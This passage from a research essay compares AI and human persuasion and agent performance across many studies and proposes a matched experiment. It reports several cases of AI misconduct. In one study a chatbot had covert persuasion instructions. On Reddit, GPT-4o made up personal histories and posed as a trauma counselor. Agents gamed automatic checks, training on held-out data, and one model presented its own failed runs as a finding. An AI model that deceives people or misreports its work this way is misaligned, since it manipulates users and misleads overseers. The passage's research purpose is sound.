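Earlier research supports the idea that borrowers care who is calling. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Luo and others, in which AI callers sold an attractive loan renewal as well as proficient human callers did. When the AI disclosed at the start that it was not human, its success rate fell by 80%. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell persuadees who their partner was, which removed a disadvantage that the debt callers could not avoid because their voices were synthetic. The disadvantage may be specific to sales and promises, because Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that labeling a message as AI-generated does not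 make it less persuasive.

Better AI callers hardly changed the final result. Upgrades between April and the autumn of 2021 raised the amount that AI collected in its four days by 3 points, but the people who took over on day 6 then collected less because the easier borrowers had already paid. Measuring only the final total would have missed most of the improvement. When AI and people share a campaign, researchers should therefore also score each persuader before the next one takes over.

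An AI that persuades less well than people can still be worth using. When Choi and colleagues subtracted callers' pay, AI's shortfall on debts near the 300-yuan cutoff was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. On larger debts, AI remained slightly less profitable than people, even before counting development costs. A company's decision to use AI for persuasion is therefore weak evidence that the AI persuades as well as its staff.

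### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A more recent campaign used modern language models but had no human persuaders. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and randomly divided 3,160 registered voters from three US states into groups. All of the voters had already used the chatbot for four weeks, and for the next eight the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week on topics they chose.

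In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. The other participants used the chatbot without these instructions, and some of them had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that argued openly about basic income.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
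|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.069 standard deviations. The one-point shift in support for the monthly payment could easily be due to chance.

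The effect was small partly because 40% of the covert group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. After five weeks, the subject had come up with only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which nearly doubled that share. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

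Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people whom the campaign did reach. The secret instructions raised the share of participants who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions changed opinions only through those conversations, the effect on the people they reached is the overall effect divided by that share:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The published figure, 0.068 standard deviations, is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Reaching everyone would have doubled the campaign's effect, but covert persuasion would have remained much weaker than open persuasion.

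More mentions did not seem to help much either. Velez and colleagues used participants' earlier chats to predict how often the subject would come up. The third of participants with the highest predictions averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but their opinions moved no further. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets may be too weak to change many minds, however often the chatbot repeats it.

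The timing of the surveys also favored the open conversation. Participants rated basic income immediately after it, while those in the covert group might have last heard an argument weeks earlier. The estimated effect on those whom the chatbot reached was 0.14 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.087 among those who had one within seven days. This pattern is consistent with an effect that fades quickly, but it is only suggestive, because people who talk about the economy on a given day may differ from those who don't. Surveying both groups after the same delay would probably have shown less than a tenfold difference.

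The need for secrecy limited the AI's persuasive power. The chatbot could bring up basic income at most once in a relevant session, and the software deleted any closing paragraph about the subject that a second AI model judged to be forced. Even so, users were 0.13 standard deviations more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to feel that their chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 more likely to find it biased. They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although their trust in it and their actual use hardly differed.

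The experiment therefore shows that a cautious, covert campaign achieved little, but not whether a professional would have done better. A matched human persuader would have to chat with someone for eight weeks about recipes and travel plans, and mention basic income only when it would not arouse suspicion. Canvassers have a much easier task because they say openly why they have come.

### How long a single conversation lasts

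The effects of open persuasion also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their three opinion studies, and 2,782 of them gave new ratings 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| | Effect right after the conversation, in points | Effect at follow-up, in points | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
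| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

At follow-up, AI kept about 14% of its original effect and human persuaders about 5%, but the human figure is too uncertain to show that AI's effect fades more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster, because its long, rapid messages left persuadees less opportunity to think of counterarguments, and opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but people who had talked to AI and those who had talked to a person were equally likely to return.

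A lasting effect of 1.9 points is small for an election campaign, so repeated contact could matter a great deal. A simple calculation shows why a single conversation says little about it. Suppose that AI's effect shrinks by the same proportion each month and that 10 months pass before the follow-up. It would then lose about 17% a month. If a new conversation every month added another 12.9 points, the total would eventually approach

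12.9 / (1 − 0.826) ≈ 74 points

That is hardly possible on a 100-point scale, so later conversations must add much less than the first, or the effect must fade faster early on than this calculation assumes. Only an experiment with repeated conversations can show how much a campaign would achieve. It would also need a group of human persuaders, because people might gain more than AI from getting to know the person they are persuading.

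### Ten attempts on the same person

There is some evidence that AI's lead shrinks with repetition. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paired people taking a ten-question quiz with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. On each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for getting them to choose the assigned answer.

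Quiz takers chose Claude's assigned answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuader's 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about one point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth, while the human persuaders' results stayed flat. With ties counted as half a win, Claude's human-relative advantage fell from about 0.57 to 0.52. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points above the human persuaders from the first study and lost 0.8 points per question, enough to erase its lead by the end.

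The AI models became less persuasive mainly when they argued for wrong answers. In those cases, the rate at which quiz takers followed Claude's advice fell by 1.6 percentage points with each question. The decline was smaller when Claude argued for right answers, and could be chance. Quiz takers also seemed to remember when Claude had tried to mislead them. After a question on which they stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite its arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders showed no such difference.

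Half of the advice in this quiz was deliberately false, so a campaign that stuck to accurate claims might not become less persuasive in the same way. Participants also answered all ten questions in one sitting, which left no time for an effect to fade or for trust to build over days. The human persuaders were crowd workers, and a professional who had to lie to the same person half the time might lose credibility as well.

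Despite these limits, the quiz exposes a problem with single conversations. A persuader who exaggerates can win the first conversation but be less persuasive in later ones as a result. Persuadees rarely penalize false claims within a conversation, but in a campaign they have time to check them or hear a rival campaign point them out.

### What professional campaigns achieve

Professionals often fail to change minds too. Velez and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, which found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. They also note that their covert effect was about as large as the effect of campaign advertisements on how much people like a candidate, an effect that an analysis of 59 experiments had found to be small.

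Longer and more personal conversations have done better. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited canvassers because canvassers in field experiments had durably shifted political attitudes through extended conversations. But AI outperformed the recruited canvassers in text chats, and that result may not apply to a long conversation on a doorstep.

Whether AI looks better or worse than professionals depends on which human campaigns it is compared with. Almost any measurable AI effect looks large next to general-election canvassing, while a covert AI remark about basic income looks weak next to the most successful long conversations. Neither comparison would be fair. Many voters in a general election already have a firm preference, whereas Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans hold settled views on it. They expect covert AI persuasion to have even smaller effects on a more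 divisive issue or in a high-profile election.

Averaging one campaign's effect over everyone targeted and the other's over participants only can also reverse their ranking. If canvassers knock on 100 doors and the 20 people who answer shift by 5 points, the intention-to-treat effect is one point. An AI that moves 100 paid survey-takers by 3 points would appear three times as effective, even though the canvassers had more influence on each person they spoke to.

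### Does AI's advantage survive outside the laboratory?

The total influence of a campaign depends on more than how well it argues. One way to write it is

total effect = people targeted × share who engage × effect on those people × share of the effect that lasts

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay everyone to take part, so they estimate only the effect on people who engage. Tadepalli argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use persuasive AI, yet there is no evidence of large real-world effects to match the strong experimental results. The main reason, in Tadepalli's view, is that AI cannot make people listen.

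Simon (2026) makes a similar case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Simon accepts that AI can persuade but calls this the easy part. Getting people's attention and changing views they already hold are harder. Simon describes a study of more than 42,000 people in which AI conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than static messages. A campaign that switched from static messages to conversations would therefore gain only if it kept at least about 70% of its audience. At the 1.7% response rate in Tadepalli's campaign example, a chatbot could have had a smaller total effect than a static message that 3% of voters read properly.

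A low response rate does not show that AI is worse than professionals, however, because voters ignore human campaigners too. An obstacle that stops both equally should not count against AI's advantage relative to humans. Kalla and Broockman's analysis found minimal effects from human campaigns, so AI's lack of visible influence does not prove that it is weaker than a professional campaign.

The outcome could depend on whether people are more willing to talk to a person than to AI. Right after a conversation, AI's effect in the re-surveyed group was about 1.8 times the human persuaders'. At follow-up, the ratio was larger but far less certain. If 1.7% of voters talked to AI and 3% talked to a human campaigner, the two campaigns would have about the same immediate effect per voter targeted. Reliable data on how often the same kind of voter responds to AI and to professionals through the same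 channel would therefore be as valuable as another laboratory contest.

The debt study has response rates for both human and AI callers, although its AI is out of date. Borrowers answered 16.3% of calls from people and 13.7% of calls from AI, a ratio of only 1.2. The AI's main problem came after borrowers answered. Phone calls may be unusual because a borrower often can't tell who is calling before answering, whereas a voter can look at a text message from an unknown sender and delete it.

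AI may be cheaper than traditional campaigning even if it doesn't get better response rates. Simon reports an estimate by Zhongren Chen and other researchers that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. At those prices, AI would persuade 1.3 to 2.1 times as many voters for the same money. This is a projection rather than the result of a campaign, and it measures value for money more than skill. AI that is slightly less persuasive than a professional can still be more cost-effective, as the AI debt callers nearly were.

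Linch's lower estimate, between the median person and the median professional, depends partly on what counts as persuasion. Linch includes building relationships, holding attention, shaping what whole communities believe and deceiving people, while Hackenburg and colleagues tested one conversation at a time. AI could beat champion debaters in a text chat and still be worse than an average diplomat or salesperson at the other kinds of persuasion Linch includes. Running a campaign also takes planning and follow-through, so a poor result may reflect weak agency instead of weak persuasion.

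Some evidence from outside the laboratory favors AI. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people share opinions and invite others to change them. Its accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's real users. In an earlier OpenAI test, in which contractors rated arguments in the style of the forum, the same model reached only about the 78th percentile.

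The Reddit result is hard to compare with professional persuasion because most of the AI's rivals were presumably ordinary users. The AI also invented personal histories, and in one case posed as a trauma counselor, which honest users could not do. Still, the result suggests that AI persuasion need not weaken outside the laboratory when people come looking for an argument. The covert chatbot was at a disadvantage because its users had come for something else.

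This evidence makes Linch's estimate reasonable for persuasion in the broad sense, but it does not show that current AI would lose a long campaign to professionals. The debt collectors beat software that could barely hold a conversation, and the covert chatbot was not compared with a human. AI's lead in single chats does not show that it would win either, because that lead shrank over months in one set of studies and over ten questions in another.

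The table shows how fully each study met the persuasion-side conditions for a matched cell. None of the studies included an agent task.

| Study | Length | Expertise | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, 300-yuan cutoff | Partly matched: up to a year for both, but people called more often at first and AI more often later | Working professionals, against AI from 2022 or earlier | Matched for the borrower: similar debts and penalties |
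| Choi and colleagues, randomized experiment | Partly matched: four days for both, but people made 29% more calls on the first day | Working professionals, against AI from 2022 or earlier | Matched for the borrower: similar debts and penalties |
| Velez and colleagues | Not matched: eight weeks of AI persuasion with no human equivalent | No human persuaders | Nothing to lose by changing a rating |
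| Hackenburg and colleagues, follow-up | Matched for one conversation and the delay after it, but not for preparation or writing speed | Crowd workers, canvassers and debaters combined | Equal but very low: only a rating to change |
| Liu and colleagues | Matched: the same ten-question quiz, in one sitting | Crowd workers only | Matched for the quiz taker: a reward for correct answers |

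## Agent tasks from minutes to a working week

AI agents have also rarely been compared with untrained people on short tasks. Three tests from outside METR come close to this comparison, because ordinary people can do their tasks in minutes.

### Short tasks that ordinary people also do

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests computer use with 369 tasks in desktop software, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. A script checks the state of the computer after each attempt. Computer science students who had not seen the tasks before typically needed about two minutes per task and completed 72%, while the best AI model completed 12%.

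In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% on a corrected version of the test. Its human-relative advantage over the students was therefore about 0.51, practically a draw.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 72.6% on the newer OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The tasks differ from those in the original test, so it is a coincidence that the 72.6% is almost identical to the students' score there.

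GAIA tests assistant tasks, such as piecing together an answer from several web pages and files. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) found that people answered 92% of the questions correctly, taking about 6 minutes on the easiest and 17 on the hardest. GPT-4 with plug-in tools answered 15% correctly, an advantage of only 0.12. The paper appeared a month after Altman's post about superhuman persuasion, so the belief that agents lagged had good support at the time.

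The people in GAIA were not typical novices either, since most had university degrees and their job was to check the questions. Their 92% score covers only questions that passed this check, so a crowd worker seeing them unprepared would probably do worse. On Princeton University's public ranking, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, scored about 75%. That would raise the advantage to 0.42, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

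ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to a test against novices. It consists of small video games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation paid members of the public more than $100 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). People could solve every game, partly because the foundation kept only games that at least two testers had finished. When the test launched in March 2026, the leading AI models scored under 1%.

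The score measures efficiency as well as success. Under the launch rules, the foundation divided the number of moves a human player took on a level by the number the AI took, then squared the result. An AI that finished a level in ten times as many moves as the human therefore scored 1% for it. The human player was the second-best first-time tester, so an AI needs to match a strong performer to score 100%.

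OpenAI reported at GPT-6 Astra's release that the model scored 99.9% and used moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In November, the foundation verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In that run, the software connecting the model to the game was adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard software, the same model scored 70.3%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard software.

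Under the launch rules, a model would score roughly 70% if it finished every level with 19% more moves than the human player, but also if it matched the player on 70% of levels and failed the rest. The first model would beat most novices on most levels, while the second would lose on almost a third of them.

These results make it hard to argue that agents lag behind ordinary people on short tasks. In single attempts against people without special training, AI's advantage in persuasion was about 0.56 in the investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues and between 0.52 and 0.57 in the quiz by Liu and colleagues. Those persuasion experiments used weaker AI models than the latest agent tests, so the comparison does not show that agency is now ahead of persuasion. But agents had an advantage of 0.51 over computer science students, whereas GAIA showed a large deficit in 2023.

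### What the short tests leave out

The tests give the AI some help that a real task might not. Developers can study the format in advance and train the AI on similar tasks, while most human participants see the format for the first time. The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores shows how much the set-up can affect results. Persuasion experiments have a similar bias, since chatbots routinely answer messages from strangers.

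Agent tasks also take longer than persuasion conversations, which typically last 14 minutes. If researchers gave agents the same limit, they would have to stop GPT-6 Astra about a third of the way through an average OSWorld 2.0 task. A person at a desk might accept a 40-minute wait for a correctly completed form, but that result would not belong in a comparison matched at 14 minutes.

Mistakes also do little harm, because researchers can restore the computer or restart the game. An agent that deletes the wrong file fails only that task. Because a program grades most of these tasks, they have a definite right result, unlike many short requests at work, such as making a slide look better.

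### METR's longest tasks

METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one 1,000-hour task, because many people or AI systems could divide them up. In a long task, each step depends on earlier ones, as when each repair to a complex system reveals another fault. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that talks to 1,000 voters for 14 minutes each has done a short task 1,000 times, whereas persuading one voter over eight weeks is a long task.

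Such tasks are expensive to make and to test on people. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For most of those 31, the human time was still an estimate.

The extra tasks made the results more precise, but not precise enough to settle close comparisons. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The top of that interval is 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times with the older task collection.

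Changing the tasks also changed the time horizons measured for the same models. GPT-5's rose by 55%, while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. This made progress look faster, with a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days instead of 165.

The shape of the fitted curve is another source of uncertainty. METR (2026) calculated that reasonable alternative curves would lower recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% time horizons by up to 100%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the maximum changes would cut the 50% horizon from 12 hours to under 8 and raise the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would then shorten the model's time horizon by a factor of about 3 instead of 10.

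By the spring, these tasks were too easy for the best agents, and the 17.4-hour estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was beyond the range that METR considers reliable. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks with much longer estimated human times, as well as tasks that were more open-ended. It estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase per year.

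At that rate, six months would turn 17.4 hours into about 55, which is longer than a normal working week. This figure is extrapolated, not measured. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, which would put the true figure between 28 and 110 hours. But a factor of two is only 3.6 months of progress, so this uncertainty makes it hard to rank two current agents but has little effect on a comparison between this year's agents and last year's.

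Agents did worse on tasks that are costly to run and on those that require judgment without fast feedback. In one new task, AI models designed a test of AI abilities, and METR's researchers rated the designs. None of the designs was useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR's own rating is milder. It puts newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", so agents are improving even on this task.

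Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reading and scoring an argument need not take long, so task length does not obviously explain that result.

### Five days against research experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closest to a fair contest over a working week. It compared AI models with 24 paid experts on eight machine learning research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The experts had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. The experts and the AI models then had the same limits of 120 hours in total and 40 hours of computing on one AI chip.

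The expert or AI model described an experiment, and a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results. The two sides therefore competed on which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Jaffe and Sherburn scored them by how much computing each needed to reach a result. If an expert took 40 hours of computing and an AI model took 20 to reach the same result, the model had a multiplier of 2.

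Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.7 on the seven problems it did not refuse, but its interval was 0.76 to 3.81, so it may not have been better than the experts.

The human standard was demanding because at least two experts attempted each problem and Jaffe and Sherburn used only the best attempt, whereas the AI models' results were averages over six attempts. If three equally skilled experts attempt a problem, an AI of the same skill has a one in four chance of beating the best of them. Claude Opus 5.5's advantage over a randomly chosen expert was therefore probably larger than the multiplier.

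How fast AI is improving on these problems depends on the measure. The best models have doubled their multiplier about every 3.0 months since December 2025 when measured by the computing needed to reach a good result, but only every 14.6 months when measured by the quality of their final results relative to the experts'.

The same coding agent did the programming for both sides, so *TasteVal* tests research judgment and not the ability to carry out a whole project, which is what most agent tests mainly measure. Jaffe and Sherburn also deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results. Both sides saw a score after each experiment, so a researcher could learn within hours whether an idea was any good.

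### Agents on real work

Real jobs offer less feedback. Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short in Hong's later trial.

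Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean that 65% of the tasks were done acceptably. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to write that 22% of runs produced no answer, and it then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's house style and still designed a cluttered graph, while a human designer made a clean one from the same request.

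The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. This fits METR's results, but two features of the trial make agents look weaker. First, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If researchers remove every task that AI learns to do, AI will always fail the tasks that remain. Second, employees who know Epoch's methods and readers set the standard. Without that knowledge, a skilled contractor might fail many of the same tasks on the first day, just as contractors take longer than maintainers to repair unfamiliar code.

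The Remote Labor Index avoids that problem by using freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human judges compare the AI's work with that of a paid professional. When the index first came out, the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the figure at 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic has since improved on. Fable 5's human-relative advantage would be about 0.16 if it beat the professional on all of those projects and 0.08 if it tied on all of them.

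That is far below the result in *TasteVal*, but the judges are not the only difference. Many of the projects require understanding images or three-dimensional shapes, which a research problem or a text conversation does not. A fair comparison with persuasion would use the projects that need only text, data and code.

OpenAI has the largest body of evidence from a single workplace. In November 2026, it estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without help, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the rates.

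| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and the mix changed between March and October, so some of the rise could come from better task choices rather than better agents. The success rates also have no human comparison group, so they cannot give a human-relative advantage. A colleague given the same brief requests might not complete all of them either.

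Agents' success rates depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

### Length, strict judges or checkable results?

Longer tasks are harder for agents. In October, the odds of success were 37% lower on OpenAI's longer group of tasks, which take humans roughly twice as long as the shorter group. That is close to the 45% drop per doubling in the earlier example of an agent with a two-hour time horizon.

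But length seems to matter less than the kind of work. The odds of success were about 11 times higher for monitoring training runs than for writing code to run models. If every doubling of length cut the odds by 37%, tasks would have to be about 39 times as long to lower the odds that much. The two kinds of work may also differ in length, but probably not by that much.

Task length also doesn't explain why agents did well against experts in five-day research contests but poorly on some of Epoch's tasks. If length were the main obstacle, an agent that can choose experiments better than a Google DeepMind researcher should be able to design an uncluttered graph.

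Experts may be stricter than automatic tests. In 2025 research, METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of 18 programming tasks, but none of its work was ready to use. The work often lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own. That model is long out of date, but the comparison is valuable because the same work was graded both ways.

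However, a strict judge lowers everyone's score, and lowers AI's advantage relative to humans only if people meet the standard more often than AI does. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to ask experts to grade human and AI work without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, for example, treats one professional's work as the standard. A second professional might match it only half the time, and AI's 15.8% would then compare with 50% rather than 100%.

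Whether the AI model can check its results as it works explains more of the pattern. *TasteVal* and METR's test-design task both measure research judgment against an expert standard. In *TasteVal*, a model could see whether an experiment had worked and try another, and AI was ahead of the experts. In METR's task, a model designing a new test of AI may have no way to find out whether the test is any good before METR's researchers read it, and AI was at best borderline.

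Results that are easy to check can help an agent in three ways:

- Developers can use them to reward correct work during training.
- The agent can use them to find and correct its own mistakes during the task.
- Researchers can grade the work automatically, which may overlook flaws that a person would notice.

The evidence for the training explanation is indirect. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, areas that developers have targeted in training and where programs can check answers. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

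OpenAI's own tasks don't fit this explanation well. Code is supposed to be easy to check, but agents succeeded at only a quarter of the tasks that involved writing code to run models. Perhaps they couldn't easily test that code on the company's real systems, or lacked knowledge the work required. Monitoring a training run, by contrast, may often mean watching for a known set of warning signs. An agent's ability to check a result while working may matter more than whether the result can be checked in principle.

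The evidence therefore suggests that the remaining shortfall arises more because tasks are hard to check than because they are long. The role of expert judges is less certain. Experts grade most of the hard-to-check tasks, so current studies cannot fully separate the effect of expert grading from that of checkability.

An agent may find a way to pass an automatic check without doing the task. METR looks for such cases before it publishes a time horizon, and Jaffe and Sherburn discarded results that broke their rules. Among the invalid results, the most common violation (33%) was training on data reserved for checking. Similarly, a persuader may raise an average rating with false claims, but persuasion experiments usually count the higher rating as a success.

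### Checkability as a fourth condition

A matched comparison must therefore hold checkability equal, along with length, expertise and stakes. If *c* stands for how easily someone can check the result, the human-relative advantage becomes

*A*(*d*, *l*, *e*, *s*, *c*)

Persuasion and most agent tests differ greatly in *c*, because a programmer can test a program immediately, but nobody can tell from one conversation whether it changed someone's mind.

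The difference in checkability probably hides part of any lead that AI has in persuasion, because the usual agent tests consist of easily checked work, which agents do best. The usual differences in length and expertise have the opposite effect and make agents look weaker than persuaders. Matching only length, expertise and stakes could therefore remove the biases against agency and leave the one in its favor.

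AI does well at persuasion even though persuasion is hard to check, so difficulty in checking can't always be a handicap. Persuasion may differ from other hard-to-check tasks in who judges the result. A plausible but flawed argument can succeed if it convinces a survey-taker, whereas an expert would reject a research plan with similar flaws. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the people being persuaded hardly noticed inaccurate claims, which suggests that flawed arguments do succeed this way. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which may reward convincing writing that nobody has verified.

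Researchers should therefore match two parts of checkability separately: the feedback available during the task and the knowledge of the person who judges the result. They could vary feedback by letting agents run tests in one version of a task but not in another. For persuasion, they could collect the other person's current rating after every message, as Moore and colleagues did, and either show it to the persuader or hide it. A persuader who can see that an argument has failed can try a different one, much as a programmer does after an error message.

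The judge's knowledge is harder to match. Researchers could ask AI to persuade specialists on a question in their field and compare the result with agent work that specialists grade. They could also ask untrained people to judge both arguments and agent work, such as travel plans or household budgets. If AI's advantage in agency grew when the judges knew less, part of the apparent gap would come from the judges rather than from a difference between persuading and acting.

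## A complete matched experiment

No known study has varied length, expertise and stakes in both persuasion and agent work, so this section proposes a protocol for one. The numbers are planning assumptions unless they come from a named source. In both domains, the performer works for the same small charity, which receives any money the performer secures.

| | Persuasion | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Persuade someone to give the charity part of a monthly bonus for three months | Correct the charity's payment records so that it collects money it is owed for three months |
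| Short version | One conversation of up to 15 minutes | One faulty record, with a limit of 15 minutes |
| Long version | Six such conversations with the same person over three weeks | Six such sessions on the same accounts over three weeks, with new payments and complaints arriving in between |
| Novices | Survey-panel members who have never worked in sales or fundraising | Members of the same panel who have never worked in bookkeeping or administration |
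| Professionals | Fundraisers with at least two years of full-time experience | Charity accounts and database staff with the same experience |
| Lower stakes | £1 a month | £1 a month |
| Higher stakes | £10 a month | £10 a month |

These options make eight matched cells, each with a persuasion task and an agent task. Only four AI groups are needed per domain, because expertise applies only to the people the AI competes with. In every cell, a harmful error costs the performer half the money at stake. False claims about the charity and changes to the wrong record both count as harmful errors.

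The agent task needs a spreadsheet but no programming, so novices have a fair chance of finishing it. It also involves no negotiation with donors or suppliers, because negotiation would let a good persuader do well.

### Recruitment and preparation

None of the professionals should have worked for this charity before. METR describes its task times as suited to someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelancer, and the fundraisers should meet the same standard. In the donation study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity, an advantage that a freelancer working with unfamiliar accounts doesn't have.

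Researchers then hold a short qualifying round in each occupation and invite the top half. Both groups of professionals receive the same hourly pay and the same bonus for each pound they secure.

Human performers must work without AI, which may deter some of the best candidates. METR (2026) reported severe selection effects in an experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers. The developers and tasks missing from the experiment may have been those that gained most from AI. Researchers should record why professionals decline to take part and how much they normally use AI, so that they can detect a similar problem.

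Everyone gets three paid hours to study the charity and practice on cases that do not count. During that time, performers may write notes and stock answers to paste in later. They are supervised while they write to keep out AI-written text.

The AI's preparation also has to be equal across domains, which it has not been so far. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI persuaders to use a strategy that earlier research had found most effective. Kwa and colleagues gave their agents task-specific instructions only on the shortest tasks. That difference could make AI look better at persuasion than at agency. In the proposed experiment, one team spends 20 hours on the AI's instructions in each domain, using only the practice cases.

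The same version of one AI model does both tasks, with the same limit on reasoning. If its developer withdraws that version during the study, the researchers stop instead of switching models. Under the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, the researchers should report the exact version, the safety measures active during the test and the methods used to get the best performance from the model. The researchers count a refusal as a failed case.

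The 15 minutes should start after the performer has read the instructions. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes and found that people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An AI reads much faster, so starting the clock earlier would give it an advantage unrelated to the task.

### Assignment, blinding and the control group

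Software randomly assigns each persuadee to the AI, a novice, a professional or a control group. In the agent task, one AI, one novice and one professional each work on a copy of every set of accounts, so none of them gets easier cases.

For the three-week campaigns, random assignment should come after a trial period. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 2,644 people registered for four weekly conversations with an AI, and only 814 finished all four. Velez and colleagues had participants use their chatbot for four weeks before assigning them to groups. Of the 4,423 who enrolled, 3,160 were active enough to be assigned, and 81% of those completed the final survey, with almost no difference between groups. People still drop out when there is a trial period, but many do so before assignment, when leaving cannot unbalance the comparison. The results then apply only to people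 willing to come back.

Every conversation, even with the AI, takes place in a booked slot. This is to avoid a problem in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where persuadees assigned to a human were less likely to get a conversation because a persuader had to be available. Booking also lets the same fundraiser return to the same person six times.

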